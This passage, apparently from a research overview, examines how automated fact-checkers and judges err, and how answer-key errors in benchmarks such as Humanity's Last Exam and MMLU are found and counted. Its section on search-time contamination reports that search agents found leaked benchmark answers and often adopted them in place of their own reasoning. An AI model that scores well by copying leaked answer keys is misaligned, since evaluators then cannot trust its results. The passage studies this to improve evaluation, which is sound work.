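More than 60% of GPT-5.2's rejections were for overstating what the video conveyed. The other two judges rarely recorded that fault and mostly rejected claims with specific details that didn't appear in the text at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured rate of misrepresenting its sources can therefore be one in 25 claims or one in five, depending largely on how strict the judge is.

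A small comparison with human annotators suggests that GPT-5.2 was often too strict. One annotator labelled 101 claims, about half of which Gemini 3 Flash had accepted, and agreed with every acceptance. By that annotator's standard, GPT-5.2 was wrong whenever it rejected one of these accepted claims. Another annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Grok 4.1 Fast more often made the opposite mistake, accepting 21 claims that the two annotators considered unsupported.

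All three judges saw only text, not the videos. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello then gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 997 claims, about half of which had failed on the text alone. The number of supported claims rose by about 125, equal to a quarter of the earlier rejections. Some of the newly supported claims described something on the screen that nobody in the video had mentioned aloud.

### Snippet checkers and research agents

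The tests on DeepFact-Bench show how these errors add up in whole systems. Huang and colleagues report each checker's precision, the share of accepted claims that are truly supported, and its recall, or sensitivity.

The test set has about 366 supported sentences and 255 unsupported ones. GPT-Researcher accepts 98.9% of the supported sentences, or 362. Its precision is 66.7%, so those 362 are two-thirds of everything it accepts. The other third is about 181 unsupported sentences, which is roughly 70% of the unsupported ones, so its specificity is about 30%.

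| Checker, running GPT-4.1 | Precision | Recall | False claims accepted, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, using snippets | 71.9% | 37.0% | about 20% |
| SAFE, using snippets | 76.3% | 40.6% | about 20% |
| FIRE, which searches until confident | 69.2% | 58.3% | about 40% |
| GPT-Researcher | 66.7% | 98.9% | about 70% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 85.7% | 88.2% | about 20% |

SAFE and VeriScore mostly err by rejecting true claims, because they label a claim "unsupported" when their snippets don't contain the evidence. GPT-Researcher mostly errs by accepting false claims, because it treats a page on the same topic as support even when the page doesn't establish the claim. Its precision is only slightly higher than the 59% that would result from accepting every claim.

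SAFE's precision is high only compared with the other older checkers. It accepts about the same share of false claims as DeepFact-Eval but rejects far more true ones. DeepFact-Eval's follow-up questions about each document seem to help it recognise support that snippets leave out, without making it accept more false claims. Overall, DeepFact-Eval was right on 83.4% of the sentences, although its own arguments had influenced some of the labels.

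A larger search budget didn't make GPT-Researcher more accurate, since its main fault is in how it reads the pages it finds. The cost of checking a claim rose from $0.18 to $0.28, while accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a difference of about five sentences. Recall rose slightly and precision fell slightly, as one would expect if the extra pages gave the agent more loosely related text to accept as support.

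Accuracy also depends on the quality of the model. DeepFact-Eval was 87.2% accurate with GPT-5 and 72.5% accurate with Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open model. Even with Qwen it did better than GPT-Researcher with GPT-4.1, so on this test the search design made up for a weaker model. The test covers only 15 reports, and DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 23 points.

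### From single errors to a score

Small error rates at each step can add up to a large one. Take an invented judge with the success rates below, each measured only on claims that came through the earlier steps correctly:

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Splits out the claim correctly | 99% |
| Keeps the necessary context | 99% |
| Writes a query that fits the claim | 95% |
| Finds the decisive document | 90% |
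| Trusts the right source | 98% |
| Reads it correctly | 97% |

The share of claims that come through all six steps is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80

so something goes wrong for one claim in five. Suppose the judge checks a long answer about the Veltham Bridge with 50 claims, 45 true and five false. On average, the process fails for nine of the true claims and one of the false ones. If every failure leaves the judge without evidence, the score depends on what the judge does next:

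| Rule for missing evidence | Claims marked "supported" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the claim unsupported | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| Mark the claim supported | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Leave the claim out | 36 of 40 | 90% |

The true figure is 90%. The strict rule, which marks a claim "unsupported" when evidence is missing, gets 18% of the verdicts wrong. All of these errors are false rejections, so the score falls by 18 points. The lenient rule looks much better here only because most of the claims are true. If 25 claims were true and 25 false, the strict rule would give a score of 40% and the lenient rule 60%, each ten points from the true figure of 50%.

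Leaving out unresolved claims gives the right score in this example, but only because the process fails equally often on true and false claims. False claims are often harder to settle, since people rarely publish evidence that something never happened. If the judge could not contradict any of the five false claims, it would leave them all out and score the answer at 100%. Reporting the number of unresolved claims beside the score would at least warn readers of this.

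The strict rule can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model writes about an obscure bridge and 90% of its claims are true, but the judge finds the decisive document only 75% of the time. The judge then completes every step correctly for about 66% of claims, and the model scores about 60%. Another model writes about a famous bridge, and 84% of its claims are true. With the original success rates, it scores about 67%.

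A similar effect could partly explain why GPT-4o's longer biographies had a smaller share of supported facts in the BAFE study. The share fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. The researchers attribute this to the model running out of facts it has learned well. But the less familiar facts in a long biography are probably also harder for a judge to find online, so some of the fall may come from false rejections.

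Failures also tend to come in groups. If the 45 true claims depend on nine documents, with five claims each, missing one document makes the judge reject five true claims. The average number of false rejections is still nine, but the standard deviation is six, compared with less than three if each claim failed independently. This makes a single run of the judge a poor guide to the quality of one answer.

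Failing a sentence when any one of its facts is rated unsupported makes SAFE reject many true sentences, but it also makes SAFE accept fewer false ones. If a checker accepts 75% of true facts and 20% of false ones, a sentence with two true facts and one false one passes about 11% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.20).

### When the search finds the answer key

A search can also turn up the benchmark's own answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied search agents on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Accuracy on those questions fell when the team blocked the site.

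Blocking one site leaves many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on six medical benchmarks, whose questions also appear on exam-preparation sites and forums. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, and had another model check whether the pages it opened contained the answer to the question. These are the results for four of the benchmarks:

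| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Agent correct just before the leak | Agent correct just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 507 of 2,089 | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 42 of 544 | 18% | 82% |
| MedQA, US licensing exam | 34 of 1,273 | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 3 of 149 | 20% | 100% |

The jump is somewhat exaggerated because the team counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer. Still, the agent often dropped its own reasoning and adopted the answer it had found.

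The effect on whole scores is smaller. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, with the highest figure on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That appears to be the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the questions where its searches never returned a benchmark-related link. But only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so copying can account for at most two points. The rest may be because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty. On MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, leaving out the affected questions lowers the agent's score from 87.3% to 84.9%.

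Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have changed its score much. They would matter more if Gemini were acting as a judge and were evaluated by how often it agreed with the answer key.

A judge that finds the answer key online is grading against it without anyone knowing. It will agree with the key more often, and that agreement will look like independent confirmation. If the key is wrong, the judge may repeat the error and cite a page that copied it. A model auditing the key could fail in the same way, by finding the old label online and accepting it.

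Restricting a judge to reputable sources doesn't always keep it from finding leaked answers. Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. The leaked page may also be the best evidence for such questions, so a judge that refused to read it would be less likely to reach the truth. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing agents on a closed collection of documents and publishing their full search records. Commercial agents typically return only a summary and a list of links, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent worked out an answer or copied it.

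## Which is wrong when a model disputes the key: the case of Humanity's Last Exam

Three teams have tried to work out whether a model or the answer key is wrong when the two disagree on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. They estimate that about 15% to 29% of the key is wrong, depending on the subject and on what they count as an error. One team's search agent disputed more than half of the answers it checked.

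### A filter that let wrong answers through

Phan and colleagues wanted questions that the leading models of 2024 could not answer, so contributors had to try each question on several models before submitting it. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified.

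A model "failed" a question if its answer differed from the contributor's, even if the model was right and the contributor was wrong. The filter therefore removed most of the sound questions, because models could answer them, and kept nearly all the questions with wrong answer keys.

Take 2,000 invented submissions, of which 100 have a wrong key. Suppose the models answer 85% of the sound questions correctly and match a wrong key 5% of the time:

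| | Submitted | Passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right key | 1,900 | 285 |
| Wrong key | 100 | 95 |
| Share with a wrong key | 5% | 25% |

In this example, 19% of the submissions pass, about the same share as in the real exam. Better models would make the problem worse. If they answered 95% of the sound questions, only 95 sound questions would pass, and half of the questions that passed would have a wrong key.

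Human reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes. Their instructions called for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer", meaning one with a single reading. But reviewers did not have to fully verify a question's rationale, the contributor's explanation of the answer, if that would take more than five minutes. The hardest questions tend to have the longest rationales, so reviewers probably checked them least thoroughly.

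After the release, Phan and colleagues offered a bug bounty, inviting the public to report mistakes. It closed in March 2025, and they removed the errors that people had correctly reported. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and deleted those whose answers were easy to find online. This makes sense for an exam meant to test more than searching, but it mostly deletes questions whose keys match what is online. It removes a question with a wrong key only if some web page repeats the mistake.

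### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, investigated the exam after finding some of its questions puzzling. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse used independent specialists and its open-source agent, Crow, which checked each answer and its rationale against the published literature.

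Crow reportedly found conflicting evidence for 53.3% of the questions, or about 171. After the expert review, FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly contradict the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the questions, or about 93. Ríos gives the full split as roughly 30% contradicted, 50% supported and 20% dependent on interpretation.

If the final figure is right, at most 93 of Crow's 171 flags (54%) were correct, and that would require Crow to have flagged every contradicted answer. If it flagged only 80% of them, about 74, then 43% of its flags were correct, and the other 97 were on the 228 answers that the experts did not count as contradicted.

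Under a more generous count, flags on the roughly 64 answers that depend on interpretation would also be acceptable. Adding these to the 93 gives about 157, so even then a dozen or so flags must have been on answers that the literature supports.

Automatically deleting or changing every disputed entry would therefore have been a poor way to repair the key, since nearly half of the changes, and possibly more, would have lacked the experts' support. Crow was more useful for deciding what the experts should read first. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, specialists who audited a model's challenges improved the key as long as the model was right in more than about 18% of disputes, and Crow was probably right much more often than that.

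The margin of 3.7 points looks too small. FutureHouse called it a 95% confidence interval, but by the usual formula, a rate of 29% measured on 321 questions has a 95% margin of about five points. For a sample of 150 questions, one standard error would be 3.7 points. If FutureHouse's figure came from such a sample, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 36%.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that both people and AI tools had validated. Dropping the contradicted answers should make scores more accurate, but the set may also favour search agents that resemble Crow, because a question is more likely to be kept if Crow can find papers that support its answer.

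### The ampule question

One disputed question is about how long hospital staff may keep using a single-dose ampule, a small sealed glass container of medicine, after opening it in a sterile environment. The key's answer is one hour. The rationale cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing sterile medicines. The contributor wrote that using an ampule immediately is best practice but that the standard allows an hour.

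FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials and not to ampules, which staff should use immediately. An independent expert agreed. That makes two readings against one, so the key's answer is perhaps better described as disputed than proved wrong. But FutureHouse also found a likely source of the mistake in a slide from 2019 meeting papers on the website of California's pharmacy regulator, which can give the impression that the one-hour limit covers ampules too. FutureHouse noticed that research agents often reach the key's answer through this slide, and suspected that the contributor had done the same.

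Suppose FutureHouse is right, and consider how different judges would mark two responses:

| Judge | "One hour" | "Use it immediately" |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed judge | Correct | Incorrect |
| Search-enabled judge that finds the slide | Correct | Incorrect |
| Search-enabled judge that reads the standard carefully | Incorrect | Correct |

The first two judges agree with the key, and the search-enabled one can cite a state regulator's website. This does not independently confirm the key, because the contributor and that judge may both have relied on the same slide.

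The slide could also mislead a model auditing the key. This is one reason to have auditors trace a claim to the document that settles it, here the standard itself, rather than stopping at a page that describes the standard.

The slide also distorts the scores of the models under test, because an agent that finds it gains a point while a model that answers "immediately" from memory loses one. The same thing could have happened when the contributor submitted the question. If the models of 2024 answered "immediately", their correct answer was marked wrong, and the question therefore qualified as too hard for them.

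### How the definition of an error changes the rate

Phan and colleagues replied to FutureHouse in a later version of their paper. They put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions that they reviewed in response to the audit. They added that the second rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed, and that this rule would be close to FutureHouse's method.

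| What counts as an error | Questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crow finds conflicting evidence | 321 in chemistry and biology | 53.3% |
| Papers directly contradict the answer, after expert review | The same 321 | 29% |
| At least one expert disagrees | A set in biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| Experts disagree under the builders' stricter rule | The same set | 18% |
| Experts disagree | The whole exam | 15.4% |

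The builders' rate and FutureHouse's differ by 11 points. Changing the builders' counting rule removes seven of those points, and the remaining four are well within the audit's uncertainty.

The counting rule can nearly double the reported error rate even when the reviewers and the questions stay the same. Suppose three specialists review 100 questions, 20 of which have a wrong key. Each specialist notices 70% of the wrong keys and mistakenly disputes 5% of the right ones. If one dissenter is enough to mark a key wrong, the review will report about 31 errors, 11 of them false alarms. If it takes two, the review will report about 16 errors and miss four of the wrong keys.

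A majority isn't always safer, because the dissenter may be the only person who looked up the standard. On the ampule question, two reviewers who found the slide would outvote one who read chapter 797.

Phan and colleagues also argue that their rates are normal for expert material, since other difficult benchmarks have similar rates and physicians often disagree about complex health questions. This is a fair reply to the charge that the exam was unusually careless, but a weaker defence of the scores. The exam's rules required each question to have a single objectively correct answer, and if competent specialists still disagree after looking into a question, it probably doesn't have one. Such a question is faulty even if its key is defensible, because a model can lose the point for an answer that many specialists would give.

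FutureHouse's own examples, by contrast, use the word "error" too broadly. One question was about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key's answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it is "noble" at all, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases exclude it from terrestrial matter. These are good reasons to drop the question, but the dispute is mostly about what "noble gas" and "on Earth" mean, and someone who classifies elements by their column in the periodic table could still defend the answer.

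Another question was about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The key's answer was nectar, and the rationale mentioned several papers in too little detail to find them. FutureHouse found records of related insects drinking nectar, but none for snakeflies. It conceded that someone might have seen a snakefly drink nectar and recorded it where a keyword search would miss it. One such record would make the answer true. The evidence against this key is therefore a failed search, which is weaker than the evidence on the ampule question, where a standard contradicts the answer. A judge that marks claims "unsupported" whenever it finds nothing would treat the two cases alike.

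Publishing the reason for each dispute would let readers apply their own definition of a faulty question. A reader correcting the key needs to know which answers are false, while one choosing questions for a new test may prefer to drop every question that competent people dispute.

### HLE-Verified: checking all 2,500 questions

*Nature* published the exam's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026. In February, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba released a revision covering every subject, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and listed 689 as uncertain, noting the expertise each would need.

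Models helped at nearly every stage. In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, answer and rationale separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and a model given a separate prompt compared their answers with the key. If strong models repeatedly failed a question, the team could send it back to experts for another review. Experts at Alibaba then decided which questions to keep, and did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right.

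In the second stage, two teams of specialists independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions. Models also proposed repairs after reading the original answer and earlier models' responses, and could leave the answer blank if unsure. Another model audited the repaired question, answer and rationale. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final choice, but in one of their prompts, a model is "the final adjudicator" and must choose one of three candidate repairs or reject them all.

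Some of the corrections are easy to confirm. One mathematics question is about the dimension of a space built from an n-dimensional one. A standard method gives (n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which simplifies to n(n + 1)/2. The original key had a different formula, and checking small cases was enough to show that it was wrong.

Other corrections depend on how one reads the question. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The question was what share of the proposals the main model would accept if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can run the two jobs with slightly different arithmetic and get different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But the contributor seems to have been asking about real hardware.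 If so, it would have been better to specify in the question whether it concerned theory or real hardware, since changing the answer also changes what the question tests.

The three groups give another range of error rates. The team changed or could not confirm 73% of the exam, but that figure overstates the error rate. Many of the 1,143 revisions affected only the rationale, which is not used in marking. Most of the doubtful questions in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain rather than known to be wrong, and the team classed questions as uncertain when it lacked the expertise to settle them.

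A more useful figure is the share of questions whose wording or answer changed, which the published scores imply was about 26% of the text-only questions. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38.0 points on these repaired questions and 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam, and 9.95/38.0 is about 0.26. This share includes corrections to notation, so the share of plainly wrong answers is lower. But there may be more wrong answers among the uncertain questions, which the team did not repair.

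### Why the repaired questions turned out to be easy

Zhai and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 on both versions of the exam, again without the image questions. They report average gains of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions. In the table, the last column is an estimate for the questions that did not change, worked out from the other scores and the 26% share:

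| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | about 36% |
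| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

The revision raised these five models' scores by eight to ten points but did not change their order. Anyone who used the original exam to estimate what the models knew would therefore have underestimated it, even though the ranking was the same.

After the repairs, all five models score higher on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones, by 19 points in Grok's case. This fits how the builders chose questions. Sound questions got into the exam only if the models of 2024 failed them, so they were usually hard. A question with a wrong key could get in even if it was easy, and models can get it right once the key is corrected.

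Scores may also have risen because experts were too ready to accept fluent answers from models, which proposed some of the repairs. The new key would then have moved toward the answers models tend to give, whether or not those answers were true. Clearer wording could also have made some questions easier. The first-stage check has a similar bias, because it could bring extra scrutiny to questions that strong models kept failing, and some of those must simply have been difficult.

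Both explanations may be partly right. New specialists could help distinguish them by answering a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old answer, the new answer, or any model's response. Physicians did this for 50 of the disputed items in Ye and colleagues' medical audit, and agreed with the new labels 74% of the time. A similar result here would confirm most of the gain.

Zhai and colleagues also compared the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between the two, fell from 63 to 28 on the exam's scale. Part of the model's apparent overconfidence under the original key came from the exam. This evidence has the same weakness as the scores, though, since a key that shifted toward the models' answers would also make their confidence look more justified.

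### HLE-Diamond and current scores

The exam's builders had announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating in response to feedback. In 2026 there is also HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 questions from the exam. The set is less than half the size of the original. Half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image.

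Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts HLE-Diamond for 10% of the firm's index of model ability. Each model answers each question once, without tools, and another model grades the answers against the key. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the set, according to the firm's October 2026 announcement of version 5 of the index.

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Errors in the key matter more at that level than they did when the best models scored 8%. If 15.4% of the original answers are wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 85%. If all of Zhai and colleagues' repairs were needed, it would score about 74%, plus a few points for repaired questions where the right answer still matches the original key. A model close to that limit can raise its score further mainly by matching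 wrong answers, and a search tool that finds the same misleading pages as the contributors did would help it do so.

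## Whether agreement among models shows that a key is wrong

The experts who revised Humanity's Last Exam did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. Other researchers rely on agreement more, partly because it is so easy to check. Anyone who has run a dozen models on a benchmark can list the items where all the models gave the same answer and it differs from the key.

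Suppose the key says that the Veltham Bridge opened in 1931, and twelve models all answer 1934. Either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake, perhaps because they learned the date from web pages that copied one another. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, weighs the two explanations. It needs three numbers:

- e, the share of items whose key is wrong
- t, the chance that the models all agree on an answer other than the key's when the key is wrong (usually because they converge on the truth)
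- m, the chance that they all make the same mistake when the key is right

The probability that the key is wrong, given such a dispute, is

P = e·t / (e·t + (1 − e)·m)

Suppose 30 of 1,000 benchmark items have a wrong key, and the models unanimously dispute 40% of those keys, or 12. If they also unanimously dispute 0.1% of the 970 right keys, that adds about one dispute, so 12 of the 13 disputes expose an error. If they dispute 5% of the right keys, that adds about 49, and only 12 of the 61 disputes expose an error.

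If models made their mistakes independently, m would hardly matter. Suppose twelve models each miss 10% of four-option questions and pick a wrong option at random when they do. They would all pick the same wrong option less than once in 10¹⁷ questions. Any shared mistakes must therefore come from something the models or the questions have in common, so we cannot work out m by counting the models.

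### Twelve models against the MMLU key

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark with more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that uses MMLU to test whether agreement among models shows that an answer key is wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they compared twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 items. On 69 items, all twelve models chose the same option, but the key gave a different one.

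An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, found the key wrong on 34 of the 69 items. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found the key wrong on 29 and left six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and on the second the experts chose a different option from the models.

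One of the 69 questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The keyed answer is that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

These counts give values for the formula. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 items, and the models unanimously opposed 34 of those, so t is 0.40. If they oppose the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 they exposed imply about 158 in total, which makes e 2.9%. The value of m depends on the six unresolved items. If the key is right on all six, m is 6 out of about 5,248, or 0.114%, and

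P = (0.029 × 0.40) / (0.029 × 0.40 + 0.971 × 0.00114) ≈ 0.91

That is simply 63 out of 69, as it has to be. The formula is more useful for estimating what the same kind of dispute would mean on another benchmark. The last three rows of this table are invented:

| Benchmark | e | t | m | Chance that a disputed key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, if all six open keys are right | 2.9% | 40% | 0.114% | 91% |
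| Cleaner key | 0.5% | 40% | 0.114% | 64% |
| Harder questions | 2.9% | 40% | 5% | 19% |
| Harder questions and a worse key | 15% | 40% | 5% | 59% |

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. This figure is too high for e because it also includes faults such as unclear questions.

The 34 older corrections are the best evidence here because the reviewers made them without reference to these models. Yue and Vance judged the other 29 from a list of questions on which all twelve models disagreed with the key, and knowing this could have swayed them in close cases.

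Unanimity was much worse at finding errors than at confirming them. It missed 51 (60%) of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected. By the estimate above, about 95 of the 5,337 items without a unanimous dispute still have wrong keys. That is 1.8%, compared with 2.9% of all items, so the lack of a unanimous dispute is only weak evidence that a key is right. A single model can prevent a unanimous dispute, either because it is weak or because it learned the published answer in training.

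### How often models share a mistake

Shared mistakes seem to be much more common on some other benchmarks. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran two small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about pictures. When two of the models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. After the researchers shuffled the answers across questions, the rate was 26% to 27%.

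On 134 of the questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates for human review. They made up 12% to 14% of the questions in the two perception categories, where small models could easily miss the same detail in a picture, and 4% to 7% in mathematics and reasoning.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions rather than from how the models were trained. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, and a good one can attract every model for the same reason. A tempting option raises m just as a shared misconception does, so the cause doesn't affect the formula.

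However, an answer counts as wrong in these figures whenever it differs from the key, so two models that both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key are counted as sharing a mistake. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 100 questions and choose the same option on 70. If the key is wrong on 20 of those 70 and the models are right, they really share a mistake on 50 of the remaining 80 questions, or about 63%, which is still more than twice the chance rate.

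The distortion is probably larger for strong models, which make fewer real mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physics faculty and graduate researchers review answers that six benchmarks had marked incorrect. In most of the audited cases, the grader, the reference solution or the question was wrong. After the experts corrected keys and repaired or removed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on one of the benchmarks rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

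*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports an even higher rate of apparent error. It sampled eight answers to each medical question, mainly from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On MedQA, the US licensing exam set, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) contradicted the key. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers contradicted the key. Accuracy on that set was close to guessing, so a mistake by the model is usually the more likely explanation, though some of the keys may be wrong. Agreement among eight answers from one model shows only that the model is consistent, so it is weaker evidence against a key than agreement among twelve different models.

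Some shared mistakes can be detected without a benchmark's key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both sentences, they must share an error. This test alone showed that at least 11% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. When checked against the true labels, the share was as high as 37%.

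Gorbett and colleagues also show what determines the overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%.

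Using models from different developers helped little in their tests of 15 open models. With one method of reading verdicts from a model's internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate models matters more. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading judges provides about as much independent information as two votes, so Yue and Vance's twelve models from three companies should count as far fewer than twelve independent votes.

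Models can also make the same mistakes because of how researchers run them. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched company filings for numerical limits in debt agreements. Other models then read 220 filings in which all four systems had found nothing, and found a limit in 16. The 16 misses came from rules that all four systems shared, such as those for selecting passages and recognising numbers, and not from overlooking a clause that the systems had been shown.

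A benchmark that uses one prompt and one answer-reading program for every model has the same weakness. Faults in the prompt or program can also hide disputes with the key. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program filled in some model answers from the key, and fixing this increased the number of unanimous disputes elevenfold.

Agreement among models is even less informative when they confer. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) describes groups of three medical agents that discuss a question before the final vote. When the agents were split two to one, the lone agent switched to the majority's answer in 59% to 72% of the cases where it had been right and in 63% to 78% of the cases where it had been wrong. Whether it was right evidently had little effect on whether it switched. Agreement is therefore better evidence against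 a key when the models answer before seeing one another's answers.

### Testing a consensus with counter-evidence

A consensus based on knowledge should withstand a challenge better than one based on a misconception. Wang and colleagues tested this on questions where all eight candidates had chosen the same answer. The model wrote search queries to find support for the other options, and the system used them to retrieve medical documents. All eight candidates then answered again with these documents, under an instruction that allowed but did not require them to change their answer.

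Wrong consensus flipped in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and right consensus in 3.3% to 5.5%, so a flip is a real warning sign. It is also a rare one. Applying the ends of those ranges to the 746 unanimous votes on MedQA gives this estimate:

| | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that flip | 14 of 100 | about 27 of 100 |
| Right answers that flip | about 36 of 646 | about 21 of 646 |
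| Share wrong among answers that flip | 28% | 55% |
| Share wrong among answers that survive | 12% | 11% |

Before the challenge, 13.4% of the answers were wrong. The share is only slightly lower among the answers the model kept after the challenge, because it kept most of its wrong answers too. The model may fail to find the right document, or may read it and still keep its answer. These rates also assume the key is correct, so some of the kept answers counted as wrong may have been right.

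When models dispute a key, a natural test is to show them the strongest argument for the key's answer. If they abandon their own answer after reading it, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the key is wrong.

### A medical audit without clinicians

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models from six providers on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed 107 of the questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. The researchers then had a model defend the key.

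Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the keys to 612 questions: 107 that every model had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 controls that every model had answered correctly. The auditor saw the questions in mixed order, with the options and the key but without the models' answers. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every key the auditor had flagged. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

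| Questions | Number | Flagged at first | Flag stood | Key wrong or outdated | Ambiguous, or another answer as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

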